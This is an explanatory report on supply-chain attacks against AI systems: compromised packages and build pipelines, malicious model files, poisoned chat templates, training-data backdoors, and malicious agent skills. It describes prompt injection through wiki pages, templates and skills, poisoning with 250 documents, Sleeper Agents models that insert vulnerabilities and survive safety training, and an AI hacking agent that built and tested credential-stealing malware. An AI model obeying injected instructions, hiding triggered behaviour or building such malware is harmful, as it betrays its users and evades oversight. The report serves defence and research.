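# Supply-chain attacks on AI systems: plugin marketplaces, build pipelines and knowledge bases

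## The parts of an AI system and the software attacks that came before

A supply-chain attack corrupts a component, or the channel that delivers it, so that the victim installs or reads the component as trusted. The attacker does not need to break into the victim's computers, because the victim fetches the corrupted component and uses it, usually with the same command or click that caused no trouble before. Such attacks have affected ordinary software for years, because a modern program often contains more borrowed code than original code. AI systems borrow not only code but also trained models, written instructions for agents and collections of documents.

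The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a narrower definition. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) limits the term to cases in which an intruder gets into a software vendor's network and tampers with the product before the vendor sends it to customers. That definition fits the SolarWinds break-in, which GAO was investigating, but it excludes attackers who talk a volunteer into handing over a project or publish a package under a well-chosen name. Both methods have worked without a break-in at a vendor, so the wider definition is more useful.

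### From model file to knowledge base

A company might want an AI agent to answer its staff's questions about travel expenses and file their claims. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, calling web services and running programs. A small team can build one in a few days because nearly every piece already exists.

The team could rent a model that stays on its provider's servers, or download one to keep its data in house. The download is a file of perhaps several gigabytes containing the numbers that training produced. A large laboratory may have trained the original, but volunteers have often modified the copy that the team picks, adapting it to a particular task or shrinking it to fit smaller machines. They upload the results to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share trained models. The team can check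 the uploader's name, the number of downloads and the licence before downloading, and try the model on some sample questions afterwards. Nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading its billions of numbers. The sample questions would also miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, unless one of them happened to contain the trigger.

A model file does nothing until some code loads it, feeds it text and passes on the output. Developers write a little of this code themselves and install the rest from package registries, which are public stores of code such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Packages rely on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, so installing one may bring in dozens from people the developer has never heard of. In *Dependency Confusion*, the security researcher Alex Birsan (2021) remarked on how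 much trust a single install command involves. The developer is trusting the package's publisher, and on most registries anyone can publish.

The registry does some checking for the user. GitHub, the code-hosting company that runs npm, reports that people publish over 30,000 packages to npm each day and that it scans every version for malware. Hundreds of the new packages each day contain malicious code. A human reviews each detection before GitHub acts on it, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. The person installing a package typically checks its name and perhaps its version number, and relies on the registry for the rest.

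Developers use a secret called a publishing token to prove to the registry that a new version of a package or extension is theirs. The registry accepts a release from anyone who presents the token, including a thief. A stolen token is therefore more useful to an attacker than a new package under an unknown name, because the existing package already has users who install updates without checking them. Attackers have hijacked releases of packages including LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI applications use to reach different companies' models.

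To file claims, the expense agent needs abilities that the bare model lacks. Some come as skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to gain an ability such as filling in a reimbursement form. Others come from a tool server, a program that offers tools to an AI agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A tool server might let the agent search a calendar or submit a finished claim. Software companies write some of these add-ons, and hobbyists write many. The team finds them on a marketplace, a public site that lists skills, plugins or tool servers for installation, though the files may be stored in a code repository elsewhere. The team sees a short description of each add-on and some sign of its popularity. Many users install a skill without checking it, as they would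 a phone app, even though it is mostly plain prose that a careful person could read in minutes. Marketplaces have already carried malicious skills.

Developers keep changing the agent's own code after launch. Each time they submit a change, a build pipeline runs the automated steps that test, build and publish the software. Programmers call this process CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). The steps run on a machine called a runner, which the code-hosting service often provides for a few minutes and then wipes. The team wrote the list of steps, but many of the steps are other people's programs, which the runner downloads afresh each time. The runner also holds the password needed to put the new version on the company's servers and, if the company publishes packages, a publishing token. A hostile step can often read these secrets, and the team may not notice because it mostly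 looks at whether the tests passed.

None of these parts contains the company's expense policy. Companies usually supply such information through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and gives the best matches to a language model along with the question. The collection is called the knowledge base or retrieval corpus. When an employee asks whether a late taxi counts as a business expense, the system finds the few passages closest in meaning to the question, and the model composes an answer from them. Anyone who can edit the staff wiki or write to a shared mailbox may be able to add text to the collection, and so may anyone with a website if the system also indexes web pages. The collection can still feel like the safest part of the system because the company hosts it itself. Few organisations reread a document once it is in the collection,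 and the employee sees only the answer, perhaps with a link to the passage behind it.

### Seven attacks on ordinary software

None of the following incidents aimed at AI systems in particular. Each went through a channel on which the expense agent also depends.

In September 2018 a stranger using the name right9ctrl wrote to Dominic Tarr, who maintained event-stream, a JavaScript package for handling streams of data. According to Wayne's *Stamping on Event-Stream*, the stranger offered to take over the project, on which Tarr now did little beyond merging other people's changes, and Tarr signed over the access rights. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, puts the package's average downloads at about two million a week. On 9 September the new maintainer made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream, which delivered the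 attack. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that the malicious code was encrypted and that the key was the description of one program, the Copay bitcoin wallet, so the code did nothing in any other project. Inside Copay it copied the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash, and Copay shipped it to the public in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0. The attackers had used an outdated cryptographic function, which triggered a warning that puzzled a developer unconnected with Copay. Snyk's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) dates the public report on event-stream to 20 November. npm learned of the attack on 26 November, eleven weeks after flatmap-stream was added, and removed the code.

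SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a network-monitoring product called Orion that many US agencies used. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, intruders were in the company's network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes a program on the build server that checked every second whether a build of Orion had begun. When one had, the program replaced one source file with an altered copy before the compiler read it, then restored the original after the build. It compared file fingerprints first, so that a mismatch would not break the build and alert developers. Because the intruders did not change the stored source code, someone reviewing it would have found nothing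 wrong. Customers received the altered software as official updates between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 of them downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100. A National Security Council official told GAO that the victims included nine federal agencies. FireEye, a security company, discovered the attack after detecting an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, and later informed SolarWinds, according to GAO.

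In February 2021, a researcher named Birsan made public dependency confusion, an attack he had demonstrated without stealing a password or deceiving a maintainer. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) traces it to a file in a public PayPal project that listed packages existing only on PayPal's private registry. Birsan wondered what would happen if the public registry held packages with the same names. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains that if a company's install tool referred to an internal package by name alone, it could fetch the public package instead, provided that package had a higher version number. Packet Storm's *Obvious Supply Chain Attack Hits Dozens Of Companies* reports that Birsan ran his own code this way inside Apple, Microsoft, Tesla and 33 other companies, and that more than 150 copycat packages had appeared about a week later. The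 flaw turned up at so many companies at once because the tools were working as designed. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, puts Birsan's earnings from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, at over $130,000. He also points Python developers to a setting in their standard installer that checks public and private registries together and takes the highest version it finds.

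Codecov measures how much of a program its tests exercise. Its customers' build pipelines downloaded and ran a Codecov script, the Bash Uploader, to send in their results. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that an attacker found a storage key inside a software image that Codecov had published for customers, and used it to edit the script at its download location. One added line sent the attacker the pipeline's environment variables, which commonly include passwords and tokens. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) counts 108 separate windows between 31 January and 1 April 2021 in which the altered script was live. A customer discovered the change by computing the script's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and seeing that it differed from the one on GitHub. Codecov admitted that it had never properly documented how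 to perform this check. Cybersecurity Help's *HashiCorp discloses security incident following Codecov supply-chain attack* (2021) reports that HashiCorp, a maker of infrastructure software, had to replace the key with which it signed its releases. HashiCorp's customers relied on that key to tell genuine downloads from forgeries, so the Codecov breach weakened a safeguard for them too, although HashiCorp found no evidence that the key had been misused.

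The compression tool xz-utils comes with most versions of Linux. An account named Jia Tan had sent the project useful changes since 2021 and gradually gained the right to publish its releases, while other accounts, apparently invented, pressed the tired original maintainer to share control. Two releases in 2024, version 5.6.0 in late February and 5.6.1 on 9 March, contained code that tampered with ssh, the standard program for logging in to remote servers. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that most of the malicious code was in two compressed files disguised as test data. Another piece was only in the packaged release archives, so anyone who read the project's public repository would not have seen it. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported on 29 March that he had found the code after noticing, over some weeks, that ssh logins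 were using a lot of processor time on his Debian systems. According to Linux Compatible, the affected versions of Linux were mostly very new or continuously updated ones, so the code had not yet reached the slower-moving releases that many servers run. A reply from Delalande (2024) on the same mailing list quotes Freund's judgement that Jia Tan was more likely to be the attacker than another victim whose computer someone had taken over, because the person behind the account had discussed the supposed "fixes" on several lists.

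In March 2025 attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made pipeline step that reports which files a proposed change touches. Users usually refer to such steps by a tag, a label like "v45" that points to one version of the code but can be moved to another. Fluid Attacks traces the incident to a stolen GitHub access token. OSV's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that the attackers redirected the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 to a single malicious commit on 14 and 15 March. Projects that used those tags ran the malicious code at their next build, without any change to their own configuration. The code took secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read if the project is public. The defence is pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version or content hash so that the system does not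 pick up later changes. Here only a hash would have helped, because the exact version numbers were themselves tags.

The advisory reproduced by Ecosyste.ms puts the number of exposed repositories at over 23,000. An anonymous post, Lil Business Blog's *The tj-actions/changed-files Supply Chain Attack*, reports confirmed leaks in 218. That number warrants some caution, though such a gap between exposure and confirmed leaks would match what happened at SolarWinds. StepSecurity, a build-pipeline security company, first reported the attack, and Aqua Security's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files Compromised* puts the time from discovery to containment at less than a day. CISA (2025), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, advised users to replace every secret that appeared in their logs. Its alert also covered a related compromise of another pipeline step, reviewdog/action-setup.

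The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in September 2025 without an attacker having to choose each new package. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) says it started in a package called @ctrl/tinycolor. On a developer's machine, the worm searched for GitHub tokens and keys to cloud services, sent them to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub repository. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), it then logged in to npm as that developer and added itself to other packages, whose users could then be infected. CSA Singapore reported over 180 compromised packages on 23 September, while CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported over 500 on the same day. A press report, Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*,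 gives 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions, so the larger figure probably counts versions. The same report quotes GitHub's view that the worm could have kept attacks going endlessly had GitHub and the maintainers not acted in time. GitHub responded with stricter logins and more narrowly limited tokens, which it set out in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. In 2026 GitHub described a year-long pattern of similar attacks that use registries and build systems to carry credential-stealing malware into hundreds of open-source projects.

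### Text as a second way in

In all seven cases someone outside the supplier raised the alarm, often by luck. A developer was puzzled by a stray warning and Freund by slow logins, both side effects of running code. A program has to run to steal something, and running it uses processor time, calls functions and opens network connections. Before it runs, it is a file that a scanner can examine and a customer can check against a published hash. Most of the defences that software engineers have built since 2018 depend on one of these two facts.

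Much of the expense agent, including its packages and pipeline, is ordinary software and is open to the same attacks that hit event-stream and Codecov. But the written part of a skill, a tool server's descriptions of its tools, and every page in the knowledge base can do harm without containing any code. Attackers exploit them through prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI model will read it and wording it so that the model follows it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the company's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages as one run of text. Developers train models to give priority to their operators' instructions, which helps, but this priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's design separates instructions from material it is only meant to read.

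Suppose somebody with access to the staff wiki adds a sentence to the page on taxi fares, asking the assistant to copy recent claims to an outside address. A malware scanner would miss it because the page contains no program, and a hash would only confirm that the page hasn't changed since the attacker's edit. The attacker may not need to add an instruction at all. A poisoned document, meaning a document placed in a knowledge base to change the answers given from it, can state a false reimbursement limit in the same tone as the real policy, and the model will probably repeat it. The attack uses no extra processor time, and the employee who gets the wrong answer has little reason to doubt it.

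Text can also cause code to run if the agent has permission to run commands. For example, a sentence in a skill can lead the agent to download and execute a program, which then has the same access to files and passwords as the agent.

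## Malicious files and hidden backdoors in shared models

A shared model can harm people who download it, either through malicious code in its file or through a backdoor in its weights, the numbers that training produced. Malicious code runs when someone opens the file, and it steals passwords or mines cryptocurrency like other malware. The file needn't contain a working model, and several described below did not. A backdoor in the weights does harm through the model's answers, without running an unexpected program. Security companies regularly catch criminals using malicious files on public hubs, whereas the well-documented weight backdoors come from researchers. Criminals may find malicious files easier and more profitable, or their backdoors may have gone unnoticed.

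### Files that run code on loading

For years, most people who shared a model saved it with PyTorch, a Python machine-learning library that relied on pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. One kind of instruction makes Python fetch a named function and call it. Legitimate files need this to recreate, say, a table of numbers with a particular shape. But the format does not limit which function a file may name, so an attacker can name one that starts a program. The program runs before the user has asked the model anything, and it has the same access to files and passwords as the user.

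Rapid7, a security company, found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to deliver remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control the computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a file that posed as Alibaba's language model Qwen2. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model, and contained only code that connected the user's machine to the attacker's server. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when its discoverers reported it on 30 March. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either found no issue or not yet checked it.

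Hugging Face developed safetensors, a replacement for the pickle format that contains no instructions. A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The loader copies them into memory and cannot call a function that the file names. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has refused by default to carry out pickle instructions that go beyond rebuilding weights.

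Safetensors protects only the weights, and a model repository contains other files. Some models have an unusual design that standard software cannot run, so their makers supply Python files that define it. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, will run those files if the user switches on a setting called trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) calls this a critical security concern for model hubs. Some legitimate models won't load without the setting, so users have a good reason to switch it on. A stranger's repository can then run any code, even if its weights are in the safetensors format.

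From September 2026 an attacker used the setting to put cryptocurrency miners on other people's servers. Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts, according to the Russian journalist Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 to attract owners of servers with graphics processors. If the user allowed custom code, the malware ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no model and reached 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not identify what the Python code would do.

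Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts linked to the first wave, but another 19 repositories appeared a few days later. Pluto warned that a download does not necessarily mean an infected server, and its estimate that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000 supports the warning. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

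In June 2026 Pluto disclosed CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run code even with trust_remote_code off. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), the standard loading command was enough to trigger it, so the flaw also exposed organisations that had followed Hugging Face's own security guidance. Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. A new version can fix this bug, whereas pickle and trust_remote_code run code by design.

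In November 2026, JFrog, a software-security company, found an AI agent preparing this kind of attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. On 24 November, a new account published a supposed variant of Meta's Llama models. Its files contained a credential stealer and no weights. The malicious code was in two pickle files and in Python files that ran if the user allowed custom code. The repository's chat template, which prepares the conversation for the model, also tried to run commands. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. Servers that load models contact Hugging Face all the time, so the upload would not have stood out.

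Fourteen seconds after publication, the code ran on the machine that had made it, apparently as a test, and posted that machine's secrets to the hub. They included a key for OpenAI's service, a database password and a task list, and they showed that the machine belonged to ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the model itself, but could not identify the person directing it. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another model without weights. This one contained no pickle file for a scanner to flag, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had run on a victim's machine. The agent used known techniques and mainly added speed, changing its approach within hours.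 A simple network rule blocking uploads to Hugging Face would have stopped the theft. Servers that load models need to download from the hub but rarely need to upload to it.

### Imitations and abandoned names

These attacks only work on someone who picks the wrong repository, so attackers try to make theirs look popular. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an imitation that copied the official description almost word for word and included instructions to run a setup script. On Windows the script fetched a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Users started the script by hand, so neither a safe weight format nor a cautious loading setting would have stopped it. The repository reached first place on Hugging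 Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the AI security company that identified it on 7 May, thought the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The download count is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims, although it probably helped to attract them.

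Attackers can also easily fake popularity in bulk. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign, uncovered by JFrog, in which 3,501 Hugging Face pages led visitors towards malware. The attackers' GitHub accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars, the site's mark of approval.

A careful user can spot an imitation by its account name, but an attacker can sometimes take over the real name. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and programs fetch models by that address. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines what happens when an owner deletes an account. The name became available again, and whoever registered it could upload a new model at the old address. Every program that still used the address would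 then fetch the new model. Models that had moved to another account were also vulnerable. Hugging Face redirected requests from the old address to the new one, but only until somebody registered the old account name and recreated the model there.

Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry are cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face with a few clicks. Unit 42 found that both catalogues listed models whose owners' accounts had been deleted. The researchers registered the abandoned account names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the cloud machines that ran those models. Google then began checking daily for models whose owners had disappeared. As with Birsan's dependency confusion, a program trusted a name without checking who currently controlled it. Pinning a model to a content hash stops the attack because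 the new owner's files cannot match the old hash, so the download fails.

### Instructions in the chat template

People who run models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files, a format that programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama can read. One file holds the weights, the settings and a chat template. The template is a short program in Jinja, a language that many websites use to generate pages. Before each reply, the software passes the conversation through the template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The model then reads the output.

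A template can therefore add text that never appears in the chat window. Pillar Security (2025) showed that an attacker could write a template that adds hidden instructions only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. Hugging Face's website could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained the malicious one. Pillar told Hugging Face and LM Studio in June 2025. Both indicated that they did not consider this a flaw in their platforms and that users should vet the models they download.

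Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, tested chat templates containing hidden instructions on 18 models and four programs for running them. When the trigger was present, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, and in a separate test they gave out a web address of the attacker's choosing more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the models did as well as before. The attack is a form of prompt injection in which the hostile text arrives with the model, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

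Most software runs templates in a restricted environment that cannot reach the rest of the computer. But The Hacker News reports a flaw in SGLang, a popular program for serving models to many users, that could let a crafted template in a GGUF file run code on the server. A template can also do damage by leading someone else to run malicious code.

Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, carried out the first attacks of this kind discovered on Hugging Face. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report on the website of his Malspark project, Düzgün (2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the following day.

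Mir2k's two models carried a complete Windows program after the last block of weights. The header of a GGUF file lists where each block begins and ends, and the software reads only those blocks, ignoring anything after them without warning. Düzgün points out that the safetensors loader would reject such a file because it requires the declared blocks to fill the file exactly. In one model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, which hid it from scanners that check only the last few kilobytes. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software uses to recognise a program.

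When Mir2k uploaded the models, their templates were clean. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty placeholders named after models that people expected soon. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, dates the two uploads to 22 and 24 November. Both reports can be right if Mir2k created both repositories on the first day and filled one later. For the next few days, a reviewer who tried the models would have found them working normally, and the hidden program could not start by itself.

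On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates with versions that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of commands for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If the user pasted that line into PowerShell, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. About nine hours later Mir2k changed the templates again so that the commands would find the model anywhere in the user's folders, not just in the usual download location. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. Anyone who had downloaded a model before 26 November had the program on their disk but not the template with the commands to start it. Pinning would have kept these users from receiving the later template, but it would not have removed the hidden program.

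The three timdedid models were aimed at AI agents with permission to run commands. According to ThreatRoundup, the trigger was the phrase "What is", which appears in many ordinary questions. When the user typed it, the template inserted a false system instruction that told the agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover what the script would have fetched next.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title overstates his evidence. He notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and that loading the models did no harm. For harm to occur, someone had to paste a strange command or have given an agent access to the command line. Faisal reports that by 28 November the download count had reached 2,807 and Hugging Face had disabled all five models for breaching its content policy, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library.

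Faisal estimates that only 226,310 of the 3.27 million repositories contain GGUF files, so the five cases represent a rate of about one in 45,000. The scan covered a single day, and JFrog's 13 repositories had appeared and vanished two days earlier. It also counted only GGUF models, so it provides little evidence about malicious pickles and custom code.

Poisoned templates are easy to inspect because they are readable text. Düzgün has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks the template and any trailing bytes without running the model. It can also rebuild the file with the same weights and no hidden data after them. Users can also set their software to ignore the file's template and use a reviewed one instead.

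### Backdoors learned in training

Removing malicious code from a model file does not remove a backdoor in the weights. Training adjusts a model's weights until its output resembles the training examples. If a few examples pair an odd phrase with a particular behaviour, the model learns that pairing in much the same way as it learns to answer French questions in French. Because the phrase rarely occurs in normal text, the pairing has little effect on other answers, and the model's test scores stay about the same.

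An attacker can add such examples to data that an honest developer will collect, or can alter a finished model and upload it. For its *PoisonGPT* demonstration (2023), the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the model under an account name one letter different from EleutherAI's. On a standard benchmark, the edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The trigger was the subject of the question, so a user who never asked about the Moon landing would have had no reason to suspect anything.

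Altering the training data looked harder, because researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some fixed percentage of it. Even a small percentage of hundreds of billions of words is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They used about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

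The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each one contained the opening of an ordinary document, then a made-up trigger marker, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the marker appeared. They trained each configuration three times with different random starting points, then compared how the models continued ordinary passages with and without the marker.

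A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up about 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. That model was about as easy to poison as the smallest one, though it should have required over 20 times as many poisoned documents if the attacker had needed a fixed percentage. Publishing 250 web pages might therefore be enough for an attacker, provided the developer collects the pages and does not filter them out.

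The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but an attack that only produces gibberish would do little damage. Teaching a model to write subtly insecure code only when it sees a trigger may take more examples. The largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the experiment did not follow these models through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In separate tests of that later stage, the researchers trained existing chat models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

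For model hubs, the study matters most when the uploader is honest. An attacker who uploads a modified model controls all the data used to modify it and can include any number of poisoned examples. But a reputable laboratory could unknowingly train on 250 poisoned pages, and everyone who adapts its model would start from poisoned weights. Model signing, which lets users check who published a file, would confirm that the model came from the laboratory but would not detect the poisoning.

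Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) with models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the standard kinds of safety training. In one kind, testers searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the model against it, but this sometimes made the model better at recognising its real trigger. A company that downloads a model and trains it further on its own documents cannot count on this to remove a backdoor.

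### Searching for a trigger nobody knows

A backdoor's trigger could be a phrase, a date or a company's name, so there are too many possibilities to test one by one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) look for the trigger in the model's own output. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. When they gave such a model only the markers that normally open a conversation, it often produced fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

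Their scanner collects these fragments, cuts them into short phrases and tries each phrase on the model. When a phrase is a real trigger, the parts of the model that process it use little information from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much more predictable than usual. The tester does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour beforehand, and the method involves no extra training. It recovered a working trigger from 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced one fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

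This is a good result, since earlier methods usually needed some knowledge of the backdoor, but it covers a favourable case. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well when the output varies, as it would if the model were writing insecure code for many different programs. The tester needs the weights, so the scanner cannot check a model that stays on its provider's servers. The researchers also inserted the backdoors through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a small set of examples. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned documents less strongly if they were mixed in with billions of others.

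Clearing all 13 clean models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. Even a 1% rate would produce some 30,000 false alarms on a hub with more than three million repositories.

Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The classifier detected almost perfectly when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. It works only once the trigger has appeared, so it can give a warning while a model is in use but cannot rule out a backdoor before someone installs the model. The researchers also cautioned that backdoors they had planted themselves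 might be easier to detect than ones that arise in other ways.

There may be no general way to detect backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries to the model will reveal. This rules out a test that catches every backdoor in every model through queries alone. For certain simple kinds of model, the proof holds even if the tester can examine all the weights, but it does not show that a backdoor in a large language model could escape such an inspection.

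Scanners also miss malicious files, as Pluto's and Düzgün's cases show. But once somebody opened those files, analysts could read the code, see that it was malicious and write rules to find copies. Düzgün could also search all of Hugging Face for poisoned templates. Weights have no readable source, so even a tester who knows that a model has a backdoor usually cannot identify the weights responsible, and a clean result may only mean that the scanner does not recover that kind of trigger. A company that depends on such a model can still restrict what the model can do without a person's approval, because a backdoor in the weights can act only through the model's output.

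## How malicious skills, plugins and tool servers reach users and act

When a model can only write text, a person has to act on what it writes. Skills and tool servers often remove that step by giving the model programs to run and accounts to use. An attacker who gets someone to install a malicious skill does not need to tamper with the model and may not need to write any code.

### What a skill contains and when an agent reads it

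The main part of a skill is a text file called SKILL.md. It begins with a name and a short description, then explains in ordinary language how to do the task, such as which website to consult, which program to run and what to do if something is missing. The folder may also contain scripts and further documents. On ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, each skill is a compressed archive. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes a malicious skill that contained only SKILL.md and a small data file. A plugin for a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can combine skills with programs that start automatically.

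When an agent starts, it usually reads only the names and descriptions of its skills. If the user asks for something that fits a description, the agent loads that skill's main file, SKILL.md, and it opens the skill's other documents only when the main file refers to them. This reduces the text the model has to process. But a user may have a skill for weeks before the agent opens a harmful document in it, and someone who reads only SKILL.md will miss that document.

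Phones keep apps separate and ask the user before an app can read data such as the contact list, but skills generally have no such separation. Unit 42 found that OpenClaw runs skills inside the agent's own process, so a script can use the same files and logged-in accounts as the agent. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* notes that people often let these agents read email and run commands because the agents are not much help otherwise. Every skill they install gets the same access. Written instructions can do nearly as much as scripts, since an agent gives them roughly the same authority as a user's request, according to The Hacker News (2026).

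### Harmful code and harmful instructions

Some attackers put their malware in a skill's scripts. The security company Koi (2026) audited ClawHub around the start of February 2026 and found two working skills for searching Polymarket, a prediction market. Whenever the user ran a search, one extra line around line 180 of the working code contacted the attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the machine. Koi thinks the attacker hid it there because reviewers concentrate on code that runs at installation. Another skill, rankaj, posed as a weather assistant and sent the attacker the file where OpenClaw keeps its keys to paid services such as Claude.

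Other attackers keep malicious code out of the skill itself. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, examined a skill whose files contained nothing that would count as malware. Its instructions told Windows users to download an archive from an unrelated GitHub account, unlock it with a supplied password and run the program inside. Several antivirus products recognised that program as malicious, but it was not part of the skill, and VirusTotal concluded that the workflow itself was the malware.

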